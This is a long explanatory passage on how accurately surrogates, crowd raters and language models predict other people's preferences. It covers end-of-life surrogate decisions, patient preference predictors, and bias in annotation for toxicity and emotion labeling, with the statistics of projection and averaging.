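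On the 70 agreements, a prediction based on the father's view is the same as one based on the daughter's. Only the 30 disagreements can separate β from λ, much as mismatched trials separated the two possible authors in facilitated communication. For every question, a researcher therefore needs to know what the patient wants, what the surrogate would want for themselves, and what the surrogate predicts. The 68% average is based only on the first and third, so surrogates could be projecting their own wishes most of the time or hardly at all.

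The estimates can still be biased if patients answer hypothetical questions carelessly, because that makes the recorded t a noisy measure of what they want. When relatives tend to agree, some of the influence of the patient's preference will then be attributed to the surrogate's, so the estimate of β will be too small and the estimate of λ too large.

### Surrogates' own wishes in their predictions

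In *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) reported two studies comparing surrogates' predictions with the surrogates' own treatment wishes and with the patients' wishes. The predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes. Family similarity alone would not produce this result, because surrogates who followed only the patient's wishes, with some mistakes, should have made predictions closer to the patient's wishes than to their own.

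Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, examined only the wrong predictions made by surrogates for seriously ill hospital patients. Of 144 surrogates who were wrong about whether the patient wanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 62.5% made a prediction that matched what they wanted for the patient. Of 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, 88.4% did so.

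These percentages can overstate projection because, with two options, a wrong prediction matches the surrogate's own wish whenever the surrogate and the patient want different things, whatever caused the mistake. The percentages also leave out surrogates who wanted something different from the patient but still predicted correctly, so λ can't be calculated from them. In the resuscitation cases, the remaining 54 surrogates apparently wanted the same thing as the patient but predicted the opposite, which projection can't explain.

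Hammami and colleagues asked 90 pairs of relatives in Saudi Arabia to rank 47 statements about the end of life from lowest to highest priority, first for themselves and later as they thought their relative would. People's predictions correlated more strongly with their own rankings (0.68 on average) than with their relatives' actual rankings (0.42). The latter correlation fell to 0.26 once the researchers controlled for the person's own ranking.

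These averages allow a rough estimate of the model's two weights. If the 0.26 is an ordinary partial correlation, the rankings of two relatives must have correlated at about 0.36, which gives a λ of about 0.6 and a β of about 0.2. The predictions depended about three times as strongly on the predictor's own priorities as on the relative's. But everyone ranked the statements for themselves first, in the same session, so their own answers were fresh in their minds. The volunteers were also mostly healthy, with an average age of 35, and a daughter who has spent months at her father's bedside may know his wishes better than they knew their relatives'.

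The surrogates were still confident in their role, rating their confidence at an average of 3.35 on a scale from 0 to 4, and three quarters said they were familiar with their relative's healthcare preferences. After adjustment for the surrogates' own views, confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.18). Spouses were the most confident, but when the researchers grouped similar rankings together, 55% of siblings' predictions fell into the same group as the relative's real ranking, compared with 38% of spouses' predictions.

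*Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads* (Tunney and Ziegler, 2015) reports a more favourable result. Pairs of people rated how much they valued health-related items and commodities, and predicted each other's ratings. Older couples predicted accurately even after the researchers removed the influence of each person's own ratings, and so did younger people who barely knew each other. Tunney and Ziegler conclude that people do take the other's perspective. However, near-strangers can't have known much about each other's particular tastes. They probably knew which items most people value, which also raises β. This knowledge would not help a surrogate recognise the rare patient who refuses what nearly everyone else accepts.

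### Predicting and deciding

A surrogate may correctly predict what a patient would choose and still choose something else. In *Perceived Social Norms Guide Health Care Decisions for Oneself and Others*, Strough, Stone and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 2,037 Americans either to make a treatment decision or to predict one. The patient, also assigned at random, was the participant, a loved one or a distant acquaintance. The options were a safer treatment with mild benefits and a riskier one that might help much more. Participants predicted that others would take about as much risk as they themselves would, but they took less risk when deciding for others.

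Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, found the same pattern within individuals. They asked 153 British people in relationships about a burdensome treatment whose chance of success ranged from 90% down to 10%. If it failed, the patient would survive badly impaired. Each participant chose for themselves, chose for their partner and predicted their partner's choice. On average, they accepted treatment for their partner at a chance of success 6.7 percentage points lower than they required for themselves and 4.8 points lower than they predicted their partner would require. Their predictions did not differ significantly from their choices for themselves.

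Neither result proves projection, because if people predicted perfectly, their average prediction for others would also match the average choice people make for themselves. The gap between participants' predictions and decisions is more informative, because it shows that they knowingly departed from what they believed the other person wanted. Batteux and colleagues think surrogates may act from benevolence, or from their own wish not to lose the person. Strough and colleagues found that participants' choices were more closely related to what they thought their family and friends would approve of than to empathy.

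This happens outside experiments too. Hammami and colleagues cite a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, October 2026) reported research suggesting that surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia influence what they recommend for patients who have it. If a doctor asks only for a decision and records it as what the patient would have wanted, nobody can tell whether the surrogate expected the patient to choose differently.

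### When one's own preference is good evidence

Projection can be a sensible way to guess another person's wishes. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes challenged his field's long-held position that it is irrational for people to assume that others share their views. He argued that a person's own answer is a sample of one, which has some value when there is no other. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain this with an urn of coloured chips. Someone who has drawn a blue chip should give a higher estimate of the number of blue chips in the urn than someone who has not drawn a chip.

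One's own answer carries a lot of weight when one knows little about what other people want. Suppose a woman has no idea what share of people would want a treatment and considers every share equally likely. After hearing from n people, k of whom say yes, her best estimate of the chance that the next person says yes is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If she has only her own answer, her estimate is 2/3 if that answer is yes and 1/3 if it is no. Two women who differ only in their own preference can therefore both reason correctly and still give estimates for the same stranger that are 33 percentage points apart.

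Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested whether people project their own attitudes onto others too much. His participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate school peer or their spouse. Overall, 65% would have been more accurate if they had given their own position more weight. Projection was excessive in 63% of those predicting consumers, but in only 16% of those predicting peers and 24% of those predicting spouses. Hoch found that people had trouble identifying other useful information and using it consistently.

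In the example of the father and daughter, a poor correction is worse than none. Suppose the daughter worries that she is projecting and changes 20 of her 100 predictions, but doesn't know where her father differs from her. On average, 14 of the changes will fall on questions where they agree and only six on questions where they disagree, so her score will drop from 70 to 62. Changing her predictions helps only if she can pick questions on which they are more likely than not to disagree.

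Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, likewise found that people's own preferences can be a useful starting point for learning somebody else's. That starting point should matter less as evidence comes in. In their experiments, participants' own preferences influenced learning only temporarily, but also had a separate, lasting influence on their choices.

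Krueger and Clement also found that the bias was hard to reduce. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 personality statements, and then what percentage of adults would agree. The students overestimated agreement with the statements they endorsed, relative to the others. Neither warning them about the bias nor showing them the right percentage after each estimate reduced it. In another experiment, some bias remained even when students knew the answers of 20 randomly chosen people who all agreed. By the formula above, a student's own answer should then move the estimate by only about four points, because it is one answer among 21.

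Dawes's defence therefore fails when better evidence is available. If a father has told his daughter that he never wants dialysis, her own feelings about dialysis are almost irrelevant. The defence also fails when the two people differ in relevant ways, as a healthy 30-year-old and an 85-year-old with heart failure may. Even between similar people, projection is accurate only on average, and the errors affect people with unusual wishes, such as the five patients in the stroke study who would have refused tPA.

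The defence also covers only what surrogates would choose for themselves, which is evidence of what the person they represent would choose if the two are alike. Marks and Arkes measured a different preference, what surrogates want for that person. This may be no evidence at all of the person's own wishes, because it can stem from how much the surrogate would miss them.

Guessing someone's wishes correctly is also different from giving testimony about them. A son who projects his own preferences onto his mother may well be right, but if β is zero, he would have given the same answer had she wanted the opposite. A doctor therefore cannot learn from his answer how she differs from him.

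### Talking about it in advance

The 2006 review found that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference to surrogates' accuracy, and that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than relatives appointed by default. Some individual studies found otherwise. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. But families who discuss death may differ in other ways from families who don't, so randomised trials are more informative.

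*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes a trial by Matheis-Kraft and Roberto in which 30 women discussed their values with their proxies and 30 did not. Proxies who had taken part in discussions agreed with the women significantly more often than the other proxies did in only 3 of 30 hypothetical situations. The dementia review counts this trial as showing a gain in accuracy, but three improvements are weak evidence, since one or two would be expected by chance at the usual significance threshold.

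A later trial in a Portuguese palliative care service, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, had a doctor lead a discussion of the patient's advance directive and tested caregivers again a month later. Agreement improved on eight of 12 questions in the discussion group and three of 12 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 58 pairs, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The evidence suggests that ordinary discussions do not help much, but it doesn't rule out that other kinds could.

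Discussion seems to make surrogates feel better informed. In Batteux and colleagues' study, people who had talked about the end of life with their partner were more likely to think they knew the partner's wishes, and those who thought so were more confident in their decisions. But their decisions were no closer to their own predictions of what the partner would choose. Doctors can follow an advance directive where it clearly covers the situation, so nobody has to predict the patient's wishes.

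### Software that predicts patients' wishes

In a 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a statistical rule could predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative could. Their very simple rule, built from opinion surveys, predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. On scenarios from earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%.

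The rule uses no information about the patient or the surrogate, so β and λ are zero. In these scenarios, years of living with someone gave relatives no overall advantage over a summary of public opinion. Both scores are higher than 68%, probably because the researchers could use only the easier scenarios, which involved familiar treatments and conditions such as coma. Relatives might have more of an advantage on questions that divide the public, where such a rule does badly.

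*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how this idea became the patient preference predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014. They wanted to use large surveys to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, religion and education, so that a model could estimate what a particular kind of patient would want. A newer proposal, the personalised patient preference predictor, would train a language model on one patient's emails, posts and other digital traces.

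Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised patient preference predictors (P4s) face a dilemma. If the patient's messages contain relevant evidence, people can read it directly and in context. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects people like the patient. The second objection is strong, because such an answer would present the average person's preference as the patient's own. The first is less convincing. A patient may have left thousands of small clues that no relative or doctor has time to read, and a model could find the relevant passages and show them to the family.

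Early tests do not show that AI predicts patients' wishes better than relatives do. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports that users agreed with an advance care planning agent 86.7% of the time. This is well above the 68% figure for relatives, but the two figures come from different people, questions and measures of agreement. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* describes tests of GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients that researchers generated from the answers of people with a history of cancer. A convincing comparison would ask real patients, their relatives and the software the same questions, and would report accuracy separately for patients with unusual wishes. Experts interviewed for *Should an AI copy of you help decide* (Belanger, October 2025) said that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate.

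### Whom patients want to decide

Even a more accurate predictor would not settle who should decide. Wendler, Wesley and colleagues, in *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*, surveyed 1,169 patients at an American hospital. Of those who had named a surrogate, 78.2% wanted that person to decide for them if they became unable to. Of those who had not, 66.1% wanted their family to decide. The rest preferred their doctors, although several studies have found that doctors predict patients' wishes even less accurately than relatives do.

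Studies differ on how many patients want relatives to decide for them. The meta-analysis *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred a surrogate to decide, with a confidence interval from 17% to 90%. Much of that uncertainty comes from one study, in which only 2% of patients preferred this. Without that study, the estimate rises to 71%.

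Wendler and colleagues' patients most often said they chose family because loved ones knew what treatment they wanted. The accuracy studies undermine that reason, and some patients might choose differently if they knew about the studies. But a patient may also trust her daughter's judgment, or want the people who will live with the decision to make it. If she tells her daughter, "Do what you think best," the daughter may use her own values without substituting them for her mother's.

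*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates, 21 of whom supported the use of predictors. The other five said they would not use one, because they had decided according to what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. A recurring view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made.

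## Raters asked to judge for another group or person

Hospital surrogates usually know the patient well, but companies that build chatbots and content filters often ask raters to answer for people they have never met, such as the author of a post or American women in general. Researchers have checked some of these judgments by asking the people concerned the same question. The raters mostly did poorly, but it is much less clear whether this was because they reported their own reactions.

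### Inaccurate and substituted labels

When a rater misjudges another group's opinion, the dataset records the wrong answer but not its cause. Suppose a man estimates that 30% of women would call a joke about women drivers toxic, when the true figure is 70%. He may have found the joke harmless and assumed that women would too. In that case he substituted his judgment for theirs, and he would have given a higher figure if he had disliked the joke. Or he may have found it nasty but heard his sisters laugh at jokes like it. In that case he holds a false belief about women in general, and he would have answered 30% whatever he thought of the joke himself. He may also have missed the point of the joke or moved the slider carelessly.

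A substituted label can also be accurate. Another man may hate the joke, assume most people do too, and answer 70%.

The right way to fix raters' errors depends on the cause. Better information about a group may help if raters hold false beliefs about it. But if raters are reporting their own reactions, the developer has unintentionally surveyed the raters, and the labels depend on whom the developer happened to hire.

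As with surrogates, researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether a rater substituted their own preferences or made some other kind of error. They also need to know the rater's own opinion of the same item, which most studies of raters leave out.

### Reading the emotions in a stranger's post

Li and colleagues asked 123 American social media users, aged 18 to 59, to label the emotions in their own posts. The users uploaded screenshots of 729 posts, a little over half of which included images. For each post, they ticked every emotion they thought it expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then saw each screenshot and ticked the emotions they thought the author had expressed. Three were in-group raters, who shared the author's age group, gender and race. The other three were out-group raters, who differed from the author on at least two of these.

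Li and colleagues scored the strangers with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the rater's ticks that the author also made. Recall is the share of the author's ticks that the rater also made. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect match and is low unless precision and recall are both reasonably high. One author posted "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and ticked love, excitement and optimism. A rater who ticked excitement and joy would have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.4.

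For the main results, the researchers calculated the scores for each emotion across all the posts, then averaged them over the emotions. This macro-average gives a rare emotion such as grief as much weight as a common one such as joy.

| Who labeled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group raters | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Out-group raters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

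The language models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. The models had a higher F1 than the in-group raters (people who resembled the author) only because their recall was higher. They found half of the emotions that the authors reported, but the emotions they ticked were correct no more often than those the in-group raters ticked.

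Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group, which may explain part of that advantage. A lone rater who noticed the optimism in the dove post would be outvoted by two who did not. The models generally agreed with one another more than the people did, so more of their labels would win a majority. When the researchers scored each person separately, average recall was 0.39 for in-group raters and 0.35 for out-group raters, well above the figures in the table. These scores are not strictly comparable with the table's, because they average over posts instead of emotions, but they suggest that voting discarded some of what the raters noticed.

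The in-group raters' advantage over the out-group raters was statistically significant but small. When raters were scored individually, the in-group averaged an F1 of 0.30 and the out-group 0.28. The gap looks much larger when each group's answers are combined by majority vote. On at least half the posts in that comparison, the out-group's majority vote contained none of the author's emotions.

Many of the mistakes have ordinary explanations. Raters did well when a post contained the word "happy" or "thank you", but badly on posts with few emotional words, such as the one about the dove, and on Reddit replies shown without the rest of the conversation. Some authors also ticked "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. Li and colleagues suspected that a few authors had labeled their posts carelessly, in which case a rater who disagreed may not have been wrong. They kept those labels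 because nobody else can verify what an author felt.

Substitution could have produced many of the same mistakes. A rater who finds the dove funny might tick amusement, and one who doesn't care about birds might tick "neutral" because they felt nothing. The low recall is also consistent with substitution, since most people feel less about a stranger's dove than its owner does. Li and colleagues did not ask raters how the posts made them feel, so their data show that the raters were inaccurate but not why.

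The small in-group advantage doesn't show whether raters infer the author's feelings or substitute their own. Raters who share the age, gender and race of a post's author may know better how such people express themselves. Or they may react to posts more as the author would, so their own feelings would match the author's more often.

### Estimating how many women would object

An author has one set of feelings about a post, but the members of a group usually disagree about it. In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore asked raters for a percentage, as Amin and colleagues later asked language models.

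The researchers chose 120 online comments, half likely to hurt women and half likely to hurt men, with a balanced spread from mild to severe. To find the true percentages of women and men who considered each comment toxic, they first had 546 Americans (274 women and 272 men) each rate 24 of the comments on a five-level scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". At least 50 women and 50 men rated each comment. A comment's female toxicity rate is the share of women who chose "toxic" or "very toxic", and its male rate is the same share among men.

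Another 258 people then took part as perspective-takers. Some estimated what percentage of women would rate a comment as toxic or very toxic, others estimated the percentage of men, and a third group estimated both for every comment. They first picked a ten-point range, then used a slider to choose an exact number within it.

Duan and colleagues split the error of an estimate into two parts. Bias is how far estimates would be off on average if the developer repeated the survey many times with new raters. Variance is how much the estimates would jump around from one survey to the next. The mean squared error adds them up:

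mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Adding raters reduces the variance but not the bias. In an invented example, 80% of women would call a comment toxic, while men's estimates of that figure average 65% and typically fall about 20 points either side of their average. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in each survey.

| Survey | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
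| 1 woman gives her own view | 0 points | 40 points |
| 10 women give their own views | 0 points | 13 points |
| 100 women give their own views | 0 points | 4 points |
| 10 men estimate women's views | −15 points | 16 points |
| 100 men estimate women's views | −15 points | 15 points |

One woman's answer is unbiased, but it is a very rough guide to what women think because she can only answer yes or no. Ten men are a better guide than one woman but a worse one than ten women. Hiring another 90 men makes almost no difference, because they share the same bias.

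The real results followed this pattern. When a direct answer from the target group and an outsider's estimate cost the same, direct answers had a lower mean squared error at every budget. The estimates, made by perspective-taking, had less variance but much more bias. When the researchers assumed that a direct answer cost ten times as much as an estimate, the estimates had the lower error on small budgets, up to about the price of one direct answer.

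The tenfold price was an assumption, since men and women were about equally easy to recruit for this study. It is realistic for some groups that developers care about, such as distressed 14-year-olds. But adults may misjudge teenagers more than men misjudge women, because men and women live together and hear each other's opinions every day. If so, cheap estimates would be worse value than the study suggests.

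### What the bias could mean

Duan and colleagues observed that raters who took another group's perspective underestimated how toxic that group found toxic comments and overestimated how toxic it found healthy ones. If 90% of women objected to a comment, raters tended to guess a lower percentage, and if 10% objected, they tended to guess a higher one.

Simple caution would produce this pattern, because someone unsure how women would react has good reason to avoid both ends of the slider.

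Projection would also produce this bias, though less obviously. Because men and women don't agree perfectly about individual comments, men will on average find the comments that women consider most toxic somewhat less toxic than women do, much as the tallest fathers tend to have sons a little shorter than themselves. Men who reported their own reactions when guessing for women would guess too low on these comments and too high on the ones women find most harmless. The same reasoning applies to women who guess for men. But projection could explain a large bias only if men and women disagreed substantially about individual comments.

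Raters tended to be less biased when they estimated for their own sex. A woman may know more than a man about what other women think. She would also do better than a man if she only consulted her own reaction, because it is one woman's reaction.

Asking for both sexes' figures at once also reduced the bias, and with it the total error. This may be because it discourages substitution. A man who has to enter a separate figure for men can record his own reaction there, and must then consider whether women would differ. However, the second question may also have clarified the task or made raters read the comment more carefully, which would help even those who weren't projecting their own reactions. Whatever the explanation, the improvement is a good reason to ask for both figures. It might not carry over to groups that largely agree, because two sliders side by side could encourage raters to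 invent a difference.

The researchers didn't ask the 258 perspective-takers what they personally thought of each comment, so the study cannot measure how much they projected. The published data would still allow a rougher check, because the direct survey recorded the views of other men. If men's estimates for women lean towards the male toxicity rate, even after allowing for the female rate, projection becomes more likely. The check could not rule out that men share a mistaken idea of women that happens to resemble their own view.

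### Calibrating with a few direct answers

Duan and colleagues also tried to correct outsiders' estimates with a handful of answers from the group itself. Their method assumes that an outsider's estimate is made up of three parts:

estimate = true rate + the rater's bias + random error.

Each rater has one bias for toxic comments and another for healthy ones, and nobody knows the biases or the true rates at the start. The method, a version of the expectation-maximization algorithm, works them out in turns. With men estimating for women, it goes like this:

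1. Take a provisional figure for each man's two biases.
2. Subtract the relevant bias from each of his estimates. For every comment, average the corrected estimates of all the men who judged it. The result is a provisional female toxicity rate.
3. Compare each man's original estimates with these new rates. His average discrepancy on toxic comments becomes his new bias for toxic comments, and likewise for healthy ones.
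4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. At a chosen round, mix in the women's own answers by setting the rate to α × (share of sampled women who said "toxic") + (1 − α) × (current rate), where α is a number between 0 and 1.
5. Run a few more rounds and stop.

If a comment's current rate is 65%, α is 0.2, and both women who judged it said "toxic", the new rate is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 65% = 72%.

Without the women's answers, the method can't detect that all the men guess too low, only that one man guesses lower than the others. If every man guesses 15 points too low on toxic comments, their guesses fit just as well with the men being unbiased and the true rates being 15 points lower. Adding more men would not reveal the mistake. One woman's yes or no is a poor guide to a single comment, but women's answers across many comments can correct a bias that the men repeat from comment to comment.

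Duan and colleagues tried one, two and three direct answers per comment, with each direct answer costing five or ten times as much as an estimate. When the budget allowed for some direct answers, using them to calibrate the estimates almost always improved on the uncalibrated method. Many estimates with a few direct answers gave the best results on limited budgets, while asking only women was usually best on large ones. Calibration worked best over a wider range of budgets when the women's answers were more expensive.

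The researchers chose α and the number of rounds by cross-validation, tuning them on part of the data and testing them on the rest. They could do this because they already knew the true rates. A developer with only three direct answers per comment would probably have to poll many more people on some comments or borrow settings from another task.

Calibration of this kind also corrects constant errors better than errors that vary from joke to joke. It works well if a man always guesses about 15 points low, for example because he thinks women are thick-skinned. But a man who projects his own reactions might guess 30 points low on toxic jokes that amuse him and be exactly right on the ones that disgust him. The method would estimate his bias at about 15 points and add 15 to every guess, which would leave him 15 points too low on the first kind of joke and 15 too high on the second. Averaging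 his guesses with other men's would cancel some of these errors, but only if the other men found different jokes funny.

Duan and colleagues do not recommend replacing direct answers with outsiders' estimates. They tested only 120 comments, one kind of judgment and two groups. They also treat the high bias as evidence that people have limited ability to take another group's perspective.

### Predicting what offends the other party

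For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues built a dataset called VOICED from about 2,300 comments on the YouTube channels of CNN, MSNBC and Fox News. A quarter of the comments were about guns, a quarter about abortion, and the rest were a random mix. The raters were Democrats, Republicans and Independents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They said whether a comment offended them personally and predicted whether it would offend the two political groups they didn't belong to. The researchers call this predicted reaction "vicarious offense".

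They concluded that neither people nor language models could predict how raters of a given political leaning would respond. Raters' political leanings, combined with sensitive issues, seemed to affect both what offended them and what they expected to offend others.

That conclusion needs a benchmark, because a divided group is hard for anyone to predict. Duan and colleagues criticise vicarious annotation for treating a group as though its members all thought alike. Suppose 60% of Democrats find a comment offensive. A Republican who predicts that Democrats will be offended has given the best available answer, but will be right about only 60% of them. Two Democrats picked at random would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The Republican therefore predicts Democrats better than another Democrat's own reaction does, even though 60% looks like a low score.

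The simplified labels can also distort how much raters disagree, because they count any answer other than "not at all offensive" as offensive. A rater who expects Democrats to be faintly annoyed gets the same code as one who expects them to be furious, but the opposite code from one who expects them not to be offended at all.

Raters also disagree about what offends a group when some of them belong to it. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), 828 Americans, including both members and non-members of the targeted groups, rated how toxic posts would be to those groups. Agreement ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A Muslim rater is better placed than an outsider to judge whether a post would be toxic to Muslims, but is still a proxy for other Muslims.

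In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) returned to the political data to study cohesion, or how closely raters agree within their own group and across groups. They examined both personal reactions and predictions, and how measures of rater quality influence cohesion.

The political data can't easily show which party understands other people best, because the groups had different tasks. Democrats predicted Republicans and Independents, while Republicans predicted Democrats and Independents. If Republicans disagreed more among themselves about what is offensive, Democrats would tend to score worse even if they understood other people equally well. The fairest comparison is between Democrats' and Republicans' predictions of Independents.

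### An analysis the political data would allow

Pandita and colleagues compared groups with one another but did not compare each rater's own reaction with the same rater's predictions, the comparison that could reveal substitution. VOICED includes the data needed to do this, because every row contains one rater's personal reaction to a comment and that rater's predictions for the other two groups.

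Projection is easier to detect when a group of raters all predict for the same people than when one surrogate predicts for one patient. For example, Republicans who were offended by a comment and Republicans who weren't are predicting how the same Democrats would react to it, so the correct answer is the same for both groups. If 70% of the offended Republicans expect Democrats to be offended, and only 40% of the others do, the predictions vary with the raters' own views, which is what the projection weight (λ) measures.

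Nobody appears to have published such an analysis. *ARTICLE* (2024), which counts 726 annotators in the dataset, instead removes inconsistent annotators and then uses a language model to imitate each political group's judgments of what is offensive. If each annotator judged a single batch of 30 comments, each comment would have about nine raters, or roughly three from each political group. That is far too few to draw conclusions about a single comment, so a researcher would have to pool the results across the whole dataset.

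Even if offended and unoffended Republicans made different predictions, they might not have based those predictions on their own feelings. Some people call almost everything offensive, both to themselves and to everybody else, so their two answers would match because of how they use the word. A researcher could largely remove this problem by comparing each rater's answers across different comments.

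Misreading is harder to remove. A rater who takes a sarcastic comment literally may make the same mistake in judging how offensive it is and how offensive Democrats will find it, even while sincerely trying to think about Democrats. Checking whether raters understood the comment would help, but the check would have to be part of the original survey.

Some projection may be reasonable, as Dawes argued, but his defence is less convincing here because people have plenty of other information about how the two parties differ over guns and abortion.

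Partisans may also make the opposite mistake about their political opponents. A Republican who enjoys a joke about gun control may expect Democrats to be offended because he enjoyed it. His own view still affects his prediction, but in the opposite direction, so λ would be negative. If some raters project and others reverse, the two effects could cancel out in the average, making it look as though nobody's own view mattered. Partisans have less reason to treat Independents as opponents, so a researcher could have the same raters judge the same comments for both groups, and look for projection in predictions about Independents and reversal in predictions about the other party.

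## How proxy error passes into a trained model

Developers usually average several raters' estimates or train a reward model on thousands of comparisons. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but a bias that most raters share remains in the average. A reward model also learns it, and further training pushes the chatbot towards it.

### What averaging leaves behind

A perspective-taker's target is the average judgment of the group's members. For an item x and a group g, Amin and colleagues write it as

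f*(x, g) = the mean of Y(x) over all members of g,

where Y(x) is one member's own judgment of the item. If 1 means "toxic" and 0 means "not toxic", and 70% of women would call a comment toxic, the target is 0.70. A man who guesses 55% has an error of −0.15.

They divide each estimate into four parts:

estimate = f*(x, g) + representation bias + processing bias + noise.

In the earlier example of the slang word "slay", a rater would show representation bias by thinking only of the few young people they know, and processing bias by interpreting the word according to their own norms. Amin and colleagues count projection as a processing bias, so substitution mostly belongs in that category.

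The two biases can compound. Let μ_r and μ_p be their averages across raters, and let μ be the sum of the two. Then

μ² = μ_r² + μ_p² + 2μ_rμ_p.

The last term is the coupling between the two biases. If each bias lowers the estimate by 5 points, their separate squares add up to 0.005, but the square of the total bias, −0.10, is 0.01, which is twice as much. If the biases pointed in opposite directions, they would partly cancel. Amin and colleagues expect them to point the same way when people judge for a group they don't belong to, because the social circle that limits whom a man pictures also shapes what he finds offensive. They expect weaker coupling in language models, where gaps in the training text are a separate source of error from later fine-tuning. The algebra is certain, but the expectation about people is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe the two biases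 directly.

For the average of k raters' estimates, the formula is

mean squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k.

Here μ is the average bias, V is the variance of a single rater's error around that bias, and γ is the correlation between two raters' errors after subtracting the average bias. For example, γ is above zero if a developer hires all ten raters from one town whose residents share a quirk that raters elsewhere don't have.

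With invented values of μ = 0.10, V = 0.04 and γ = 0.2, the first term is 0.010, the second is 0.008, and the third is 0.032 divided by the number of raters.

| Raters | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 22.4 points |
| 3 | 0.0287 | 16.9 points |
| 10 | 0.0212 | 14.6 points |
| 100 | 0.0183 | 13.5 points |
| No limit | 0.0180 | 13.4 points |

The first ten raters remove more than half of the error, and the next ninety remove very little. The error can never fall below 0.018. Recruiting in several towns might reduce the 0.008 that comes from correlation, but it would not reduce a bias that men in every town share.

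Projection can produce such a bias. Suppose each man's estimate gives equal weight to the true figure for women and his own reaction (a projection weight, λ, of 0.5). If 70% of women but 50% of the men find a comment toxic, the men's estimates will average 60%, a bias of 10 points, as in the table.

### People and language models as estimators

To compare people with language models, Amin and colleagues reused Duan and colleagues' 120 comments, along with women's and men's ratings of them and estimates of how each sex would rate them. They added 97 non-binary Americans, some of whom rated the comments while others estimated how non-binary people would rate them. The language models received similar instructions and never saw the true figures.

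A single GPT model estimate had a lower error than a single person's estimate for women, men and non-binary people. The human perspective-takers tended to guess too low, and their answers varied much more than the model's. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. Each woman answered only yes or no, which is a crude estimate of a percentage.

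People did worse when they estimated for a group they didn't belong to, and the gap was larger when women estimated for men than when men estimated for women. One large model's error changed little with the target group. Amin and colleagues consider this consistent with coupling, but ignorance of the other sex would also produce a gap, and their own illustration of coupling had men misjudging women, which is the direction with the smaller gap.

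The evidence for a correlation floor is also indirect. The error of human panels stopped falling after the first few members, as the formula predicts, but the paper reports no value for γ, and its method could hardly have produced one. The researchers simulated panels of up to ten by drawing repeatedly from the real perspective-takers for each comment, who numbered about eight for women and fewer for the other groups. The error of panels drawn this way levels off at the average error of those few people, whether that error came from a general bias, a quirk they shared or bad luck in who signed up.

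In a second dataset, of conversations with chatbots, all 16 models tested became less accurate as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Error also tended to be higher for less common groups. Narrowness alone does not explain these errors, because several models did better on young men with little education than on young people in general.

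Some models also estimated a group's ratings less accurately when they reasoned step by step. For example, 89% of non-binary raters found a comment calling all men trash toxic, but a Qwen model estimated 42% after reasoning that the insult was not aimed at non-binary people. Amin and colleagues call this "criterion drift", because the model applied a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would say. A person makes a similar mistake when asked about a group if they answer from a rubric.

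Training can make a model's estimates more uniform without making them less biased. Amin and colleagues compared models before and after the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In one mid-sized Gemma model, the average bias grew from about 1 point to 10, while the variance shrank to roughly a thirtieth of its earlier value. The assistant version still had the lower total error, but a developer who checked only the consistency of its answers would have missed the bias.

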